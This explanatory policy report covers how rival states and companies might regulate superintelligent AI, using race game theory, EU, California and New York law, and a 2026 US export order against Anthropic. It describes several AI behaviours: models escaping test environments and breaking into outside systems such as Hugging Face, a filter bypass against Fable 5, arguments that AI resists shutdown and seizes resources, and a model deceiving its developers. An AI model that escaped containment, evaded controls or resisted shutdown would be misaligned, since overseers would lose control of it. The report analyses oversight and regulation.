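# How to regulate the development of superintelligent AI among rival states and companies

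## What would be regulated, and why rivalry makes it hard

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026 it is still hypothetical, though Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned that it is coming soon (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Regulating its development would mean binding both the companies that might build it and the governments that host those companies and may want them to win.

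Superintelligent AI does not yet exist for inspectors to examine, so the rules have to apply earlier, to frontier models. These are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that train them are called frontier companies. In the United States the main ones are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their leaders and the head of the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In China the leading developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. All three have published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

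The United States and China are therefore the two states that matter most. The Trump administration made the rivalry official policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, which states in its first sentence that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

Much of the urgency comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Part of this is already happening at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Waldvogel (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's research and development tasks in September 2026, up from none in February. People supplied only supervision and high-level direction on these tasks, though Claude did none of them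 fully autonomously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, sees at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" or "SI" the federal term for all artificial intelligence, not just superintelligent systems (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). US agencies must use it in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

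The definition comes unchanged from existing law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the chapter on AI cover any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people.

The title of a federal document is thus a poor guide to its subject. Giella notes that the State Department presents Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but then writes plain "AI" four times further down the same web page. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the federal definition, his ban would also cover spam filters, although he meant superhuman AI.

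Other politicians have refused the change. Governor Gavin Newsom directed California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near the superhuman level. The federal meaning may also change again, because the president's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

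### Why researchers disagree about the danger

The argument that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, or to a permanent loss of control, starts from how companies make these systems. Developers train a model until it behaves well on the cases they can check, rather than writing its aims line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell from its parameters what it will pursue elsewhere. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any aim has some reason to resist shutdown and to gather money and computing power, because these help it achieve that aim. Overseers can notice and correct faults in a system weaker than they are, but they might get no second attempt with one that out-plans them in every field. On this account, a system could cause extinction without malice if it took over land, energy and industry for its own purposes and so destroyed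 the conditions people live in.

Recursive self-improvement would make this worse by shortening the time people have to notice a fault and by letting a flawed model shape the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over self-improvement without constraints. There are small precedents for losing control. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Those cases are evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that a model could hold out against everyone trying to stop it.

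Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Some see no sign that today's models hold stable long-term aims, and think the argument relies too much on imagined machines when real ones mostly follow instructions. Others accept the claim about aims but doubt that progress would be so fast, because even a brilliant research system has to wait for chips, electricity and the results of experiments. Still others question the motives behind the claims. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found "some marketing" in Anthropic's account along with much sincere belief, and the analyst Michael Spencer pointed to the large funding rounds going to start-ups on this theme; *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes both. Commercial motive is a fair reason to discount a company's forecasts, but it does little to weaken the underlying argument, because Good set out its core half a century before any company had such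 a product to sell.

No measurement settles how likely a catastrophe is. The disagreement still has legal consequences, because a government's willingness to accept limits depends partly on its own estimate of the risk.

### Counting the computation

The dependence on chips, which gives doubters one of their arguments, also gives regulators something to count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and lawmakers can attach a duty or a prohibition to any model above a set amount, a compute threshold. The estimate is a multiplication:

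operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, which is below 100 per cent because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. A company running 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It reaches 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same chips pass 10^25 in under three days, while a company with a tenth as many needs more than nine months to reach 10^26.

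An inspector who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation could not tell whether the run had exceeded a limit of 10^26 operations. Anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent is a reasonable guess, which over those 29 days gives a total between 0.75 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26. The number of operations is also only a proxy for capability, which is what regulators care about. Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold permits more capability every year.

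### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed on a limit, and each can keep to it or race past it. Each gets 3 points if both keep to the limit and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the table, A's points come first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the reasoning is easy to find in politics. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the leading companies to slow down together, leaders of rival firms backed him. Trump rejected the idea,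 citing Chinese competition, according to the coverage that Waldvogel links.

Now add an inspector who detects a violation with probability d, and a penalty P for the violator. Racing against a rival who holds back yields 4 − d × P on average, and holding back yields 3. Restraint is stable only if

d × P > 1

With a penalty of 5 points, inspectors have to catch more than one violation in five (d > 0.2). With a penalty of 2 points, they have to catch more than half. A penalty of less than 1 point doesn't deter violations even if inspectors catch every one.

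In this game, the same condition also makes holding back the better choice against a rival who races, provided that each violator faces the penalty whatever the other side does. That requirement is hard to meet between states. If the only penalty for racing is that the other side stops holding back, it can't deter a state whose rival is already racing, and mutual racing is stable again.

The 1 in the condition is the gain from cheating, 4 − 3, and it may be far too low. If a developer that raced alone won a lasting military or economic lead worth 10 points, d × P would have to exceed 7, and a penalty of 5 would fail even with perfect detection. False accusations also make the condition harder to meet. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant developer with probability f, holding back is worth only 3 − f × P, and the condition becomes (d − f) × P > 1. With a penalty of 5 and f at 0.1, d has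 to exceed 0.3.

### Accidents, enmity and information

The table treats racing as a yes-or-no choice and leaves out accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lets safety vary by degree and includes accidents. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

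When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, with n the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), or teams choose total safety if that number is 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

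The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. For μ = 1 its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

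In this model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can lower the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then rarely a weak team tempted to cut precautions. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut precautions.

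The model by Armstrong and colleagues includes no inspector and no penalty. They propose merging teams, building trust, and steering research towards methods in which recklessness brings less advantage. Their result also suggests that an inspector who tells each side how far the other has got could provoke the corner-cutting that the agreement is meant to prevent. Reporting only whether each side has kept to the limit would reveal less.

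### Where the game misdescribes the race

Many companies and states are racing to develop superintelligent AI, and a limit has to hold for all of them. If ten developers each independently have a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only about 60 per cent. A government may also have to police companies whose cheating would benefit the government itself.

The players also disagree about how dangerous racing is. Suppose that passing the limit carries a probability q of a catastrophe in which every player loses L points, including those who held back. Racing alone then yields 4 − q × L, and restraint is stable without an inspector once q × L exceeds 1. If L is 20, this requires a probability of catastrophe above 5 per cent. A government that puts the probability at 10 per cent holds back out of self-interest, as long as its rival does. One that puts it at 1 per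 cent sees an expected loss of 0.2 points and races. With inspection added, the condition is q × L + d × P > 1, so the less a player believes in the danger, the more likely detection or the heavier punishment must be to keep it from racing.

Two governments can both fear a shared catastrophe and still race if neither trusts the other to hold back. If a rival is already racing, and a second racer barely raises the risk of catastrophe, holding back gives up an advantage and does little to protect anyone. Each government also counts only its own share of the loss, while most of the people who would suffer have no part in the decision.

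For anyone drafting a rule, d and P raise three practical questions. The first is verification, or how anyone would detect a breach. The second is jurisdiction, or whose law applies to the violator. A heavy fine in California would do almost nothing to deter a Beijing laboratory with no business or assets in California. The third is enforcement, or what happens to the violator and who has both the power and the will to do it.

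## Laws already passed in the EU, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires companies training frontier models to assess the risks of their own models, disclose some of what they find and report accidents. The EU has gone furthest, because its regulators can also order a model withdrawn from the European market. None of the three laws forbids superintelligence or limits how much training compute a company may use.

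### What the EU requires

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and follow EU copyright law. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, estimates that this covers 5 to 15 developers worldwide.

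A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that a model will pass it. Two weeks after passing it, the 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would have reached almost six times the threshold. But companies plan training runs of this size well ahead, so they should normally notify the Commission before training begins. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2025), a developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission can also consider other evidence of a model's capabilities, such as benchmark results and its reach in the EU market.

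The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The risks covered include loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

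A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, fills in the details. Under its safety chapter, a company first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. It then assesses each model during development and after release, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable under that framework. When it puts a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a detailed report with its test results. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

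The Code also covers the first steps of recursive self-improvement by listing the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper (2026) warn in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a developer could describe its own offices as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

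Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, and Euronews (2026) reported that it was the notable exception among leading Western developers. Like any company outside the Code, Meta must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

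In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The amendments also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule in August 2026.

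### The first months of EU enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

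The AI Office used the mildest of these powers within three weeks. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

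Two incidents made the AI Office's requests urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating both (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The known enforcement so far consists of these requests and investigations, without any fines or recalls.

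The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and company staff discuss how to meet the rules. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but it relies on companies being candid. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI also told the AI Office. Either way, the EU first heard about it from the company responsible. The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, for businesses that build on other companies' models and for complaints from the public. These could make violations more likely to be detected without sending inspectors into laboratories.

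### California and New York

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million (law firm Goodwin, 2025). Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

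*California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers development and internal use as well as sale.

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and the governor signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. Kwon and Casper found the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical. The main terms compare as follows:

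| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| **Revenue threshold for most duties** | $500 million | $500 million |
| **Report of a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **If death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential |
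| **Registration with the state** | None | Required, renewed every two years |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | None in the Act |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's whistleblower rules protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on the investigation. These rules matter because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has ignored its own tests. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made companies' assessments of internal risks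 confidential. New York's legislature had first approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million.

Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident too. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would have to meet a different test. It could qualify, for example, if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of a model, notice before anyone is hurt and owe California no report, even though a regulator would most want to study such near misses.

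The revenue test leaves another gap. Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to make superintelligence its first product. A start-up with that plan could raise billions from investors, use far more than 10^26 operations to train a model and still have less than $500 million in revenue. It would not have to publish a framework, and SB 53's penalty clause would not apply to it.

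A large developer violates California law if it breaks its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, so the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court itself.

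### Would the fines deter anyone?

In the earlier game, a penalty deters a violation only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be about $12 billion. If the AI Office caught half of all violations and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine for a violation would be $6 billion. That is plenty to make a company file its reports, but not enough to outweigh a lasting lead in AI, since a 1 per cent rise in the value of a $1 trillion company is worth $10 billion.

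A fine of this size would probably also come late. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software, more than three years after opening the case. A frontier company could train several generations of models in that time.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.00025 per cent of Alphabet's annual revenue, or less than a minute and a half of sales. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2 per cent. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, the cluster of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour, so a developer that delayed training for more than five hours to comply with the law would lose more than the fine. A hundred violations would still cost Alphabet only 0.025 per cent of its revenue, so such a fine would not be a deterrent even if detection were certain.

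Besides paying a fine, a company found to have broken its published safety rules could lose customers and give investors grounds to sue. In Europe, the larger threat is losing the market. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose as much from eight weeks of complete withdrawal as from the maximum fine. But the Commission has political reasons to hesitate before ordering a withdrawal. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

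### Models that never leave the company

A recall would not have helped against the model most involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because that model was not on the market. OpenAI described it as an "internal-only research model" in a report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Whether the AI Act covers such a model is disputed.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies "placing on the market" a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. According to Huxiu's commentary, these provisions together leave a structural gap, since the most dangerous behaviour may appear before release.

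Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a way round this. The Act also covers AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that let them act. It applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An AI agent that does research inside a company needs access to code and computers, so it is almost certainly a system. On Pistillo's reading, the Act covers the agent's model from the day the company starts using the agent.

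One main objection is that the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, and that recitals can guide the reading of a law's articles but not override them. The other is that the Act exempts systems built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or improve its manufacture. By that standard, the exemption would cover a model trained to show researchers how deception arises, but not one that helps build the next commercial model.

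That argument is persuasive for a system that staff in Paris or Dublin use. It is much weaker if a company uses the system only in California, because that is not "own use in the Union". Another clause of the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, and a lawyer might apply it to code that an internal model wrote for a product sold there. But that clause concerns systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models. A company that wanted to be more certain of avoiding those duties could deny its European staff access.

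A company can also release a model in the United States and withhold it from Europe. It has no EU duties for that model because it has not placed it on the EU market. If it later launches the model in Europe, the duties reach back to the large pre-training run, which the Commission considers the start of a model's lifecycle, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025).

The EU AI Act covers Chinese developers of open-weight models that Europeans can download, because those models are on the EU market. But a developer with no European assets has little reason to pay a fine, and a recall cannot retrieve the copies already on people's computers.

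The investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic may settle some of this. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act, but Andrš warns companies not to assume that. Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. Even if the Act does cover testing, the Commission would learn less about internal models than about released ones because, as Kwon and Casper point out, the Code requires the detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. Until then, regulators mainly see the company's general framework and its reports of serious incidents.

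The American state laws explicitly cover internal use. A company's framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, a term neither law defines. Both laws require summaries, not the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily through February as engineers retrain it and connect it to new tools. If the company considers each change immaterial, it need not disclose any of them separately, and the next quarterly summary may describe a very different system.

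Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to ask for information, but not which models those companies run. California has no register. Illinois has gone further, according to Huxiu, with a law that makes development itself a trigger for regulation and relies on yearly outside audits.

### What the laws could and could not stop

Suppose a company in California trains a model to do AI research, uses it only internally, and finds in its own tests that the model might soon design a successor nobody can oversee. Under SB 53, the company has to include this risk in its next quarterly summary. If it promised in its framework to halt at this point, continuing would be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company could rewrite the framework, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and continue legally. If it never promised to halt, continuing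 would break no rule. The law's penalty clause provides for financial penalties but not for orders to stop training.

The EU could do more if the company wanted to sell the model or its successor in Europe. The AI Office could examine the model, order the company to reduce the risk, and keep the model off the market if the company refused. But a company that cared more about building a successor than about European sales could leave the European market and continue its work at home.

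These laws are better suited to preventing carelessness and concealment than to restraining a race. They discourage companies from hiding serious accidents, lying about their tests or punishing employees who report dangers. They also give governments an early record of what companies know, which any stricter rule would need. They are weaker in a race because they punish a company for breaking promises it can rewrite, rather than for the danger it creates.

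### The federal attempt to override state laws

The state laws may not survive, because the Trump administration and its allies in Congress want a single national rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

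Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, normally requires a statute from Congress or a valid federal regulation. Otherwise, a court has to find the state law unconstitutional. The task force could argue that California is regulating commerce between states, which the Constitution reserves to Congress. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farms it affected were in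 other states. A free speech challenge may have better prospects. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content, and a company could make a similar case against having to publish a safety framework.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework that would override state rules. The question was still unresolved in October, when Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would displace some state laws. Supporters of overriding state laws argue that up to 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. That is a serious argument against contradictory state laws, but New York largely copied California's law, and a company can meet most of the requirements of both with the same documents. If Congress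 removed the state laws without replacing them, only the EU's law would remain of the three, and it is weakest against a model that an American company keeps for internal use.

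## The US export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, while Congress was still debating the state laws, the Trump administration used an existing federal law to restrict exports of Anthropic's two most advanced models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing the restrictions, and it shut both models down worldwide within hours. Ten days earlier, Trump had set up a voluntary framework for companies to show such models to the government.

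### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and chooses those partners with officials.

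Trump added that nothing in these provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He could not have created one this way anyway, because a president needs a statute to impose licensing, as the legal site Just Security pointed out, and Trump invoked none.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

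Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of their report. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). He required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026).

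### How using a model became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, a regulation, lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

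BIS can do this by sending a single company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The agency had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

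Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa opens the file containing Fable 5's trained parameters, or weights, at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. If the weights are controlled technology, this counts as an export to India by Anthropic.

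The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the weights are the part of a model that best fits export law. But customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a model running on servers the company controls, and the model returns answers. For the order to cover customers, Lutnick had to treat this exchange as a release of the technology itself.

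That was the weakest step in his reasoning. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A 2016 BIS rule added that technology is not released merely because someone could access it, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

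The government could respond that access to a model's answers might transfer part of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument unconvincing, because a programmer can also reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, and the deemed-export rule exempts that version.

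Under another theory Rozenshtein suggests, an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify blocking such answers, but not all answers unless Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous ones. Neither theory explains why Lutnick used a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries to cut off a nurse in Canada.

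### The evidence behind the order

Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not say what made it likely. Rozenshtein reports a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. In later tests, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the test, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly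 supported the company. If the result is right, foreign spies could get the same help from a Chinese model, so the order did not deny them anything the bypass offered. The tests do not rule out a more serious bypass that nobody had yet found.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both its original safeguards and those it added after the order, and found them extraordinarily strong.

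Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the blacklisting had been right. His reaction doesn't establish why Lutnick acted, but without published evidence or standards, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment.

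### What Anthropic could do about it

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could apply for licences through the BIS website. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS did not need their approval to send the letter. The restrictions would last until BIS changed or withdrew them.

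Export regulations also let a company appeal a BIS decision to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but the decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. The under secretary was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. Companies have limited recourse in court because Congress exempted the 2018 Act from the general statute under which they challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made both arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June.

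Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

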